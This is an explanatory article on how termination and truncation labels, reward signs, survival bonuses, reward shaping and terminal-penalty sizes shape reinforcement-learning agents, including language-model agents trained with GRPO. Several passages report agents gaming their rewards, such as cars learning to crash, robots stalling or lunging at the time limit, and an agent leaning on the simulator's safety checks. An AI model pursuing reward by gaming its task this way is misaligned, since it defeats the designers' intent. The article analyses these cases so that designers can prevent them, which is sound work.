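# Episode termination and reward design for unsafe outcomes in reinforcement learning

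## Episodes, rewards and what an ending means to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that scores what happened, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to train walking robots, simulated cars, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that solve problems and operate software.

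Most reinforcement learning is divided into episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, after which a new attempt begins. The designer chooses what ends an episode, such as a crash, an arrival, a time limit or a submitted answer. This choice determines which later rewards the agent can still collect, so it affects which behaviour earns the most reward. If an accident ends the episode, the termination rule and the reward for the accident together determine whether the agent learns to avoid harm, to accept it in exchange for other rewards, or to seek it to end the episode.

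### A car on a route

Suppose an agent is learning to drive a car along a fixed route in a simulator. Ten times a second, it receives the state, a description of the situation (position, speed, other vehicles), and picks an action, some mix of steering, throttle and brake. The simulator computes the next state, and a reward function written by the designer returns a number, perhaps 1 for each step of progress and 10 for arriving. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes that rule. This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process, or a partially observable one (POMDP) if the agent sees only part of the state, as a driver does at a blind corner.

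The quantity that training tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a car that collects rewards of 1, 1 and then 10 has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10. Without discounting, a car whose only reward is 10 points for arriving has the same return whether the trip takes ten minutes or ten hours. Discounting also keeps the return finite on a drive that never ends, where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

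Discounting makes an agent short-sighted. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for 37 percent of its full value, and a reward one minute ahead for about a quarter of one percent. The choice of γ therefore determines how long before a collision the penalty for it can noticeably influence the agent's decisions.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent expects from that state onwards under its current policy. Learning algorithms estimate it without waiting for each drive to finish. They use the fact that the return from any step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next one, and they put the current estimate V(s′) of the next state in place of the return nobody has observed yet. This substitution is bootstrapping. It gives the one-step learning target:

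y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here d is 1 if the episode terminated at this step and 0 otherwise. The learner moves V(s) slightly towards y and repeats this over a very large number of steps. The gap y − V(s) measures how much better or worse the step turned out than expected. Many algorithms use these gaps to calculate an advantage, which they then use to make an action more or less likely in future.

The flag d can affect the target more than anything else in it. Suppose the car earns 1 on this step, γ is 0.99 and the estimate for the next state is 80. The target is then 80.2 if d = 0, but only 1 if d = 1. Ending the episode lowers the target by 79.2, even though the designer has written no penalty for crashing.

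The usual justification is that a terminated episode can be treated as entering an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. The value of this state must satisfy V = 0 + γV, so for γ below 1 it is zero and the target reduces to r. Setting d = 1 therefore has the same effect on the learner as sending the agent into that state, since no later reward counts. Whether this is bad for the agent depends on what it would otherwise have collected. Termination is a loss for a car that expects a return of 80, but a gain for one that expects −80 because every second on the road brings a negative reward.

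### Termination and truncation

Theory commonly assumes that an agent can act indefinitely, but in practice episodes need to end. Most researchers follow Gymnasium's conventions for ending them. Gymnasium is an open-source library that provides a standard interface between environments and learning algorithms. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gymnasium* that the classical definition of a POMDP has no function for deciding whether a state is terminal. Engineers add one because they need it. The interface's two main calls are *reset*, which puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode, and *step*, which carries out one action. Each step returns the new observation, the reward, and a separate flag for each of two kinds of ending.

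An episode terminates when the agent reaches a particular state, typically one in which the task has succeeded or failed, and the value after that state is zero. An episode is truncated when time runs out, although it could have continued. Because the agent would have gone on collecting rewards, the learner still uses its estimate of the final state's value.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly that number of laps. It may cross the line on a course that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash can happen. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race would continue, so it gives up some reward within the original laps and drives more safely towards the end of them.

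Older versions of the interface had a single flag, *done*, which meant only that the environment needed resetting. Many programmers used it as d in the target. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the library's maintainers, reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, handled the two endings correctly. In the car example, using *done* as d gives a vehicle cut off by the clock on an empty straight a target of 1 instead of 80.2, although nothing was wrong with the driving. Worse, the agent's observations normally don't include the clock, so the learner cannot tell this stretch of road from the same stretch two minutes earlier. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tutorial shows the faulty line beside the corrected one, which replaces *done* with *terminated* in the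 target.

The one correct tutorial used TensorFlow Agents, a library whose step function returns a discount factor instead of a flag. This works because the product γ(1 − d) is a single number, equal to γ while the episode runs and 0 when it terminates. Mathematically, it could also take other values.

Some time limits are part of the task. If the task is to cover as much ground as possible in ten minutes, reaching the ten-minute limit is a termination. The agent then has to observe the time remaining, because the same position on the road has a lower value with five seconds left than with five minutes left.

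The definitions disagree in some cases. Towers and colleagues count any state-dependent reason for stopping as termination and describe truncation as time-based. The Farama Foundation post classifies an ending by whether its condition is part of the task, and gives a robot stepping over a physical boundary as an example of truncation, even though that condition depends on the robot's state. A car that leaves the mapped test area would terminate under the first definition and truncate under the second, and the learning target would differ by the car's entire expected future return. The post's criterion seems better, though it requires the designer's judgement because the simulator alone doesn't determine the label.

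Algorithms that spread credit over many steps need both the termination flag and the truncation flag. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for these calculations, describes what each flag does in generalized advantage estimation, which adds up successive gaps between target and estimate. Only the termination flag removes V(s′), but either flag stops credit from flowing back from the next episode into this one. After a truncated step, the next state stored in memory is the starting state of the following episode, so the program has to obtain the true continuation value separately. A batch of recorded steps may also run out while the car is still driving. The episode has not ended in that case, so the learner bootstraps as usual.

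### Ending the reward, resetting the simulator, stopping the car

People say "the episode ended" of three different events.

Ending the reward is bookkeeping inside the learner. It sets d to 1, and nothing need happen to the car.

Resetting the simulator puts the car back at the start, but it doesn't show whether future reward is zero, because the automatic reset in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common* happens after both termination and truncation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends time limits even for tasks with no natural end, because frequent resets make the agent's experience more varied. According to the paper, a common mistake is to treat these cut-offs as endings of the environment itself.

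Stopping the real system is a physical event, such as applying a brake, cutting the power, or having a safety driver take the wheel. The theory's absorbing state describes this poorly, since a car halted in the fast lane can still be hit from behind. Likewise, the racing car that crosses the line on course for a crash does no damage only because the simulation stops there.

Any of the three can happen without the others. For example, when a safety driver takes over, the real car carries on under human control, but the designer still has to choose how to log the takeover, and that choice can push the policy in quite different directions. If it is logged as a termination, the learner counts no reward after that point, which acts as a penalty if the expected future reward was positive. If it is logged as a truncation, the learner uses the estimated value of continuing, so there is no penalty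 unless the designer adds one through the reward.

### Language-model agents

The same terms apply to language models with a few changes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for working out which actions earned a reward, Zhang (2026) distinguishes two cases. When a model answers a single question, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. When a model uses tools, the natural action is a whole turn, such as a message containing a command, and the state includes files, web pages and databases that the model sees only in part. Researchers usually call an episode of either kind a rollout. Rollouts with tools last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, agents averaged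 about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Such a rollout generally ends when the model signals that it is finished. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the agent at each turn either calls a tool or takes a finish action, which closes the episode and returns the answer. The reward depends on whether that answer matches the correct one. A reward computed only from the final result is called an outcome reward, while a process reward is given for individual steps. *RC-GRPO* (2026) adds a limit on the number of turns and uses "terminates" for both endings. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the older interface, a step call with a single *done* flag.

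Resets are also harder with a language model agent than with a driving simulator, which returns to its starting state in one call. Zhang notes that feeding the same text back into a language model does not restore the environment outside the text. If an agent has deleted a database table, the next rollout starts without that table unless the training system can also roll back the database.

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a value model beside the policy, and for language models that usually means a second network of comparable size. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of G outputs for the same question, scores each one, and computes

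Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where *std* is the standard deviation. Every token of output i then has this one number as its advantage. The group mean does the job of the value estimate, so a rollout counts as good if it beat the others from the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. A clipping rule takes away the incentive to move any probability far in one update, and a further penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

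The formula has changed little since. *ReMaRL* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which would otherwise be zero when every rollout in a group scores the same. The numerator is also zero in that case, so the group provides no learning signal about the task. For agents, *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) describes the same practice of applying one advantage uniformly to all steps of a trajectory. "Every token" here means every token the model wrote. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the multi-turn version sums over turns and then over the action tokens within each turn, and that some methods explicitly mask out text returned by a search tool. *DeepSeekMath* also has a process-reward version, closer to the return in the driving example, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the reasoning steps that end at or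 after it.

The GRPO formula has no V(s′) term, so it has no place for the flag d. A rollout that hits the turn limit keeps the score it had earned by then, with no estimate of what it might have earned later. GRPO therefore treats termination and truncation the same way unless the designer distinguishes them in the reward. All the actions in a rollout also share one advantage. Zhang observes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. By the same arithmetic, if a rollout ends with the right answer, GRPO reinforces a reckless command as much as the careful actions around it.

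For both cars and language models, then, the designer must decide what ends an episode. It can be a failure, a goal, a time limit, or an intervention, in which a supervisor or safety program takes over or stops the agent before the failure occurs. If a failure ends the episode, the designer may also add a terminal penalty, a negative reward given once at that point, and must choose its size.

A violation is an action or state that breaks a stated safety rule, and many violations don't end the episode. For example, a car may drift over a solid line and drive on, or an agent may open a file it had no permission to read and then finish the job. The designer can subtract reward immediately, or record violations as a cost, separate from the task reward, and set a limit on that cost. Partial termination reduces how much future reward counts after a violation, while the episode continues. A gate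 withholds the task reward from any rollout that contains a violation.

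## When ending the episode pays: failures, goals and time limits

Because no reward counts after termination, the sign of the ordinary per-step rewards largely determines whether an agent tries to end its episodes or prolong them. This is true both when episodes end at a goal and when they end in a crash.

Take the car again, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps that is part of the task. The designer wants it to arrive quickly, so every step gives a reward of −0.5. A car that wanders for all 200 steps without arriving has a return of

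−0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −43.3

If a crash gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, crashing on the first step has a return of −10, about 33 points higher than the return from wandering.

Driving to the goal may still be better. If arrival carries a bonus of 20 and the car gets there at step 50, the return is about −7.5, slightly above the return for crashing. But if the route takes more than about 56 steps, crashing gives the higher return. Even on the shorter route, the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn that the goal is worth reaching. Early in training, it is choosing between crashing and wandering. If it learns to crash immediately, it explores almost none of the road and is unlikely to find the goal later.

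Now suppose the designer instead gives +0.5 per step to reward the car for staying on the road. This removes the incentive to crash, but the car gets a higher return by driving in circles than by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal at step 50 gives about 19.8 from the steps and 12.2 from the discounted bonus, or 32 in total, while driving in circles until the time limit gives 43.3.

### Adding a constant to every reward

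The two versions of the car's reward differ only by a constant: the second adds 1 to every step. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of an episode of n steps by

c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

If the agent cannot affect an episode's length, because all episodes have the same length or never end, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the agent can end the episode, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. In the car example, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 1 point to the discounted return of a car that crashes immediately, 39.5 points for one that arrives at step 50, and 86.6 for one that stalls.

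| Behaviour | Return at −0.5 per step | Return after adding 1 to every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on the first step | −10 | −9 |
| Reach the goal at step 50 | −7.5 | 32 |
| Drive for 200 steps without arriving | −43.3 | 43.3 |

Designers of walking robots and simulated bodies often add such a constant on purpose and call it a survival bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, gives a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

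The size of the bonus matters. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested all the policies without the bonus so their scores were comparable. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, clearly scored best. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, presumably because the reward also included forward speed and falling produces some. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step.

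Standing still was even easier to learn when the policy set target joint angles instead of forces, because the walker could hold a standing pose with one fixed set of angles and collect the bonus indefinitely. To discourage this, Reda and colleagues first trained the walker from a wider range of starting poses. They tested one learning algorithm on fairly simple bodies, so the best value they found, 1, shouldn't carry over to other robots, though the two ways of failing probably will.

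### A simulated car that learned to collide

*Reward Redesign*, a developer's write-up of a traffic project, describes an agent that learned to crash, much as the arithmetic predicts. The agent controlled an automated vehicle on a ring road in SUMO, a traffic simulator. At first the developer left SUMO's collision checks on, and the simulator altered the agent's speed command on 4,829 of 4,872 steps. The agent learned to accelerate constantly at about 1.5 m/s² while SUMO did the braking. The developer then turned the checks off and added three replacements: a penalty for gaps under 5 metres, an emergency brake for gaps under 2.5 metres, and a reward of −1 for a collision, which ended the episode.

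The agent began to collide, partly because the emergency brake checked for collisions only a tenth of a second ahead. The write-up attributes the problem mainly to the reward, which subtracted points for speed errors, spacing errors and control effort, and so could never rise above zero. It was about −0.5 per step, or −2,500 over an episode of 5,000 steps. By ending the episode, a crash at step 100 avoided roughly 2,400 points of this penalty and added a penalty of only 1. Discounting narrows the gap, but with γ = 0.99, an endless stream of −0.5 per step still totals −50, fifty times the collision penalty. A larger collision penalty could have made crashing worse than continuing, though the size needed depends on the episode length and the scale of the other rewards.

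The developer also tried relabelling the collision as a truncation, so that the learner would bootstrap from the estimated value of continuing instead of treating that value as zero. *Reward Redesign* reports that this did not address the incentive but does not explain why. Two possible reasons follow from the learning target.

Suppose first that the estimate for the crashed state is an accurate −50. With the truncation label, the target for a crash is −1 + 0.99 × (−50) = −50.5, while the target for another ordinary step is −50. Crashing no longer looks better than continuing, but it looks worse by only 0.5, and ordinary noise in training can easily hide a difference that small.

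The estimate is also unlikely to be accurate. The simulation resets after a collision, so no recorded step starts from the crashed state, and nothing corrects the network's estimate of that state's value. If the network happens to estimate it at −20, the target for a crash is −20.8, which is still about 29 points higher than the value of driving on.

The developer proposed fixing this by making the reward non-negative. If J is the total error on a step and J_max the largest possible error (875.9 with four vehicles), the new reward is (J_max − J)/J_max. Perfect driving gives 1 and a collision gives 0. At γ = 0.99, an agent that drives well can expect a return approaching 100, so it loses nearly all of that if it crashes, even without an explicit penalty. The loss also grows automatically with the rewards at stake. According to the write-up, a safety layer that had failed under the old reward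 worked after the change, but it includes no collision figures.

This solution suits a ring road, which has no destination. On a route with one, the same reward would encourage the car to delay its arrival.

The proposal also turns SUMO's collision checks back on, but its reasoning here seems weaker. Apart from scaling, the new reward is the old one plus a constant. If the checks prevent collisions, the agent can't shorten the episode, so adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. An agent that always accelerates and lets SUMO brake should compare with a careful driver just as it did under the old reward.

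### What agents learn from a time limit

A time limit can produce similar distortions even without an accident. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* demonstrated this with a small grid that has goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most three steps. The researchers trained three versions of the same agent.

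The first agent could observe how many steps remained. It went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was, which is the best policy for a three-step task. The second could not observe the remaining steps, and its learner treated time-outs as terminations. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The third could not observe the remaining steps either, but its learner bootstrapped at time-outs. It always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy if the three-step limit exists only for training.

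The second agent errs because it averages over different amounts of remaining time. A cell next to the 50-point goal has a learned value of 49. When the agent moves there from a cell two moves from the goal, it bootstraps from that value two-thirds of the time, and the time limit ends the episode the other third. The farther cell's learned value is therefore −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31. This is too low when the agent has time for both moves and much too high when only one step remains, because its best option then is to stay put and receive 0.

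A visible clock can also make risky behaviour worthwhile. In another of the paper's tasks, a car sits in a slow queue nine places from an exit. Waiting has a 50 percent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance, but also a 10 percent chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With plenty of time left, the car can wait and be almost sure of arriving. When it is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is more likely to succeed, and a collision loses only a reward that the car might have missed anyway. The agent that could see the clock learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time remaining, while agents without the clock settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking. The first agent found the best policy for this reward, but the reward leaves out the harm of a collision, which a designer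 may care about.

The same paper reports both kinds of distortion in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With a 300-step limit and a visible clock, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. Without the clock or discounting, it learned to stay in place and collect the upright bonus. With bootstrapping at time-outs, a robot trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

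Those experiments used PPO, a policy-learning algorithm. Reda and colleagues later found the same benefit from bootstrapping at time-outs with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a store of past steps. The improvement was clearest for the simulated bodies Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others.

Current libraries such as Gymnasium let a learning algorithm distinguish termination from a time-limit cutoff. But they use whatever label the environment supplies, and the algorithm can still treat both endings the same way.

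### Three ways to mislabel an ending

The first error is to record a time-out as a failure. With positive step rewards, this makes good driving look worthless when the time limit interrupts it, as in the earlier example where the target fell from 80.2 to 1. With negative step rewards, it makes a car that idles until the limit look better than it is, because the time-out appears to end the negative rewards. If the designer also applies the failure penalty at every termination, an agent that survives until the limit receives it too.

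Treating time-outs as true endings also harms learning from stored experience. The agent's behavior affects which states it is in when time runs out, so old records become misleading as the policy changes. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* repeated an earlier gridworld experiment in which performance had fallen sharply as the replay buffer grew. When the learner bootstrapped at time-outs, buffer size made almost no difference.

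The second error is to record a failure as a time-out. The learner then values the state after a crash as though the car could drive on, so a crash without a penalty can get the same target as an uneventful step. The target no longer reflects the future reward lost by crashing, and only an explicit penalty can discourage the crash. When rewards are negative, crashing spares the agent further negative rewards, and the same mislabelling removes some of that incentive, which is why the SUMO developer tried it.

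The third error is to record a goal as a failure or a time limit. Correctly labelled goals and failures both set d to 1, so the learner can distinguish them only by the reward. If the program applies its failure penalty at every termination, or leaves out the arrival bonus, a car with positive step rewards will learn to stop just short of the finish.

Recording the goal as a time-out inflates its value. The target becomes the bonus plus γ times the estimated value of the goal state, and no later experience corrects that estimate. If the network gives the goal state about the same value as the state just before it, each update raises both. With a bonus of 20 and γ = 0.99, the values would stop rising only at 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000, as if the car received the bonus at every step forever. Training might end long before that, but the agent would already overvalue every route that passes near the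 goal.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

A designer who writes the reward by hand can at least check its sign. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a neural network called a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from an expert's demonstration and not from the agent. The agent gets more reward the higher D is, while the discriminator keeps training to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's. The formula the designer chooses to turn D into a reward can determine the reward's sign before any learning begins.

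*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compared the usual reward formulas. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it always gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, while log D is never positive and always gives it a reason to stop. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily tells the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. A preference for longer or shorter episodes that comes from the formula rather than the demonstrations is known as survival bias.

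The paper's worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The expert never takes the backward step, so the reward for that step under −log(1 − D) is about zero. The looping agent still gets a higher return than the expert it is supposed to imitate, because it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. With γ = 0.99, the direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the final step to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, that reward is about 63 percent of the final step's.

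Survival bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so that it carried no information about the expert, and trained Hopper on the resulting constant positive reward. The robot scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed a method that copies the demonstrations directly. Any constant positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright, which is most of the task in Hopper.

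The same formula was also tested on tasks where speed counts. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With −log(1 − D) and zero reward after the episode, the arm completely failed to learn the behaviour from 600 human demonstrations.

The paper's method learns a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of assuming that this state is worth zero. It adds a marker to the state description for whether the episode is over, and the discriminator learns a reward for that absorbing state as for any other. Ending the episode then gets a high value if experts tend to finish quickly, and ending it early gets a low value if they stay upright. An absorbing-state reward of r per step adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return at the end, so a learned reward of 0.1 adds 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The researchers found that calculating this sum directly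 was much less stable than letting the learner estimate it from repeated steps. With the change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Other methods keep the absorbing state at zero and shift the reward instead. The right direction for the shift depends on whether the episode ends in success or failure. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) studies object-handling tasks in which success ends the episode. Positive learned rewards would encourage the agent never to finish, so the method subtracts the largest possible reward at each step to keep the rewards negative.

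In traffic simulation, episodes usually end in a collision or a departure from the road, so the reward has to be shifted upward instead. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mostly negative reward often drives simulated vehicles to terminate as fast as possible. An earlier method added a fixed 5 to every reward. But a more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so with a fixed constant, improving the discriminator weakens the agent's incentive to avoid a collision. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recalculate the constant in each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

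The researchers tested the change on the earlier method with two sets of real traffic recordings, averaging the results over seven training runs. The share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.09 to 0.67 percent on one set and from 1.38 to 0.70 percent on the other. The runs varied enough that the first improvement is less certain than the second. On the second set, the vehicles also ended up slightly further from where the real ones had gone, by an average of 9.05 metres compared with 8.51 without the change. Similarly, in experiments with the researchers' own model, higher targets generally made the vehicles more robust, but past a certain point their driving became less realistic.

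The paper describes the original constant as encouraging survival without changing which behaviour is best by the discriminator's standard. That seems mistaken wherever a collision ends the episode, because the constant reduces collisions by changing which behaviour has the highest return.

### Shaping rewards and the last step

Designers also add reward along the way to speed up learning, for example by paying a car for getting closer to its destination. This practice, reward shaping, can change what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

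F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The method works because each potential that the agent gains on one step comes off again on the next. Over a whole episode, almost everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out what remains after N steps:

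shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on the agent's actions, so it cannot affect the choice between policies. The potential of the final state s_N can affect that choice, because it depends on the agent's actions and no later step cancels it.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, so the agent should choose the second. With shaping, and leaving out the starting potential that both options share, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 990 against 109.9, and the agent prefers the wrong ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Cancelling the shaping reward only on the last step does not help, because the states just before the two endings may also have unequal potentials. Setting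 the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem, because the last step then takes back whatever shaping reward the agent has accumulated.

Grześ applies this rule to any state at which an episode stops, including one where it reaches a time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say the same about truncation. The rule is right for a learner that counts nothing after the time limit, but a learner that bootstraps there seems to need the opposite. Under shaping, a state's value is its original value minus its potential, so adding the estimate for s_N already removes the leftover Φ(s_N). Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

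Shaping also shows how to add a constant safely. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. The guarantee requires a potential of zero at the end, so shaping must add 100 to the final reward instead of 1. In the car example, this raises every return in the −0.5 column by 100, to 90 for crashing, 92.5 for arriving and 56.7 for wandering, so their order does not change. An ordinary constant shift leaves out this larger final addition, which is why it can turn an agent that drives to the goal into one that stalls.

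Many programmers now train a neural network to learn the potential instead of writing it by hand. Training doesn't ensure that the network outputs zero at a terminal state, so the programmer has to impose that condition explicitly, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Even correct shaping can mislead an agent early in training. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Ordinary states have negative potentials and every ending has a potential of zero, so any ending produces a positive shaping reward. Breaking a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, gives the agent 0.9 before it has picked up the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. Over the whole episode, this reward only offsets the starting potential, and the best policy is still to leave the decorations alone. But an agent that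 has not yet delivered any coffee has just received a large reward for breaking something. Giving bad endings a lower potential would bring back the error in Grześ's example. Müller and Kudenko conclude that shaping cannot create a preference for ending in the goal. Even without shaping, the reward for reaching the goal has to be higher than the reward for failing.

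## How large the penalty for a final failure must be

Designers often set the terminal penalty by trial and error, but under some conditions they can calculate one that is large enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a short formula for it. They call a state irrecoverable if no action can prevent a later failure, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. They call an action unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state. The penalty therefore has to deter an action that may come many steps before the failure.

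### Comparing the best unsafe return with the worst safe one

Suppose the environment is deterministic, ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action always leads to failure within H steps. After failing, the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

The best an agent can do after an unsafe action is to collect r_max on each of the H steps before it fails. Its return is then at most

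[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can still avoid failure forever. Even if every reward along the way is as low as possible, its return is

r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is sure to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

In practice the episode usually ends at the failure, so the agent doesn't keep receiving −C at every later step. The learner can instead set the value of the failed state to −C/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an endless stream of −C, as Thomas and colleagues do. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106, so the one-off penalty must exceed about 10.6. With H = 100, the one-off penalty must exceed about 173.

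| Steps from unsafe action to failure | One-off penalty at γ = 0.99 | One-off penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 173 | 105 |
| 600 | 41,500 | 823 |

A longer delay between the mistake and the failure raises the required penalty, because the agent has more time to collect rewards and discounting shrinks the penalty. If the car makes ten decisions a second and its mistake comes ten seconds before the crash, it can collect up to 63 points in between, after discounting. Discounting over the same ten seconds reduces a penalty to 37 percent of its size, so the penalty must exceed 173 points to outweigh those rewards. Without discounting, it would only have to exceed the 100 points available before the crash.

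In this table, a larger γ lowers the required penalty, but with other rewards it can raise it. If every reward is −0.5, the formula gives a one-off penalty of 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, whatever the delay. In this case the penalty has to outweigh the incentive to crash early and avoid future negative rewards, which grows with γ because those rewards are discounted less.

In the proof, H is measured from the unsafe action, but in the paper's formal assumption it is measured from the irrecoverable state that the action leads to, one step later. Under the assumption's definition, the exponent should be H + 1, and the two penalties become 11.7 and 176. The difference is small, but a designer who wants the guarantee shouldn't set the penalty exactly at the value calculated with exponent H.

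Thomas and colleagues tested the formula on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. They removed the usual survival bonus. Their algorithm learned to predict the robot's movements, simulated ten steps ahead, and recalculated C from the rewards seen so far. Over five training runs, it earned similar or better returns than several methods that don't make such predictions, with a fraction of their safety violations. The predictions probably account for some of this advantage, because the learner can practise on simulated falls. The penalty also mattered, because the same kind of algorithm with C = 0 had more violations.

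### The agent needs a safe course

The derivation assumes that a safe action leaves the agent able to avoid failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) made this condition explicit in *Safe Value Functions*. They define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy never fails. Failure is certain from any state outside the kernel, and they assume that it comes within a fixed maximum time.

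Under certain conditions, there is provably a finite threshold for the penalty. Above it, every optimal policy that starts inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can be avoided, stays there and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best policy's return, because that policy never receives the penalty.

Their threshold depends on the best safe policy's lowest value in the kernel. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, if this lowest value is zero and failure comes ten steps after the mistake, the required penalty is 11.6. This is 1 more than the 10.6 above because their version lets the agent collect one more ordinary reward in the failed state. If the best safe policy's value is at least 50 throughout the kernel, the threshold is negative, so the reward lost by failing is enough to deter the agent without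 any penalty.

In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses a point a second until it reaches the far end, but gains a point a second while falling off the edge. Each second of delay cuts a reward or penalty to 37 percent of its value. To deter a fall that lasts one second, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4; for a five-second fall, it must exceed about 295. The researchers therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked failures, which here is going over the edge. This works only if the earlier failure makes the later one unavoidable. Otherwise, the penalty also discourages behaviour from which the robot could have recovered.

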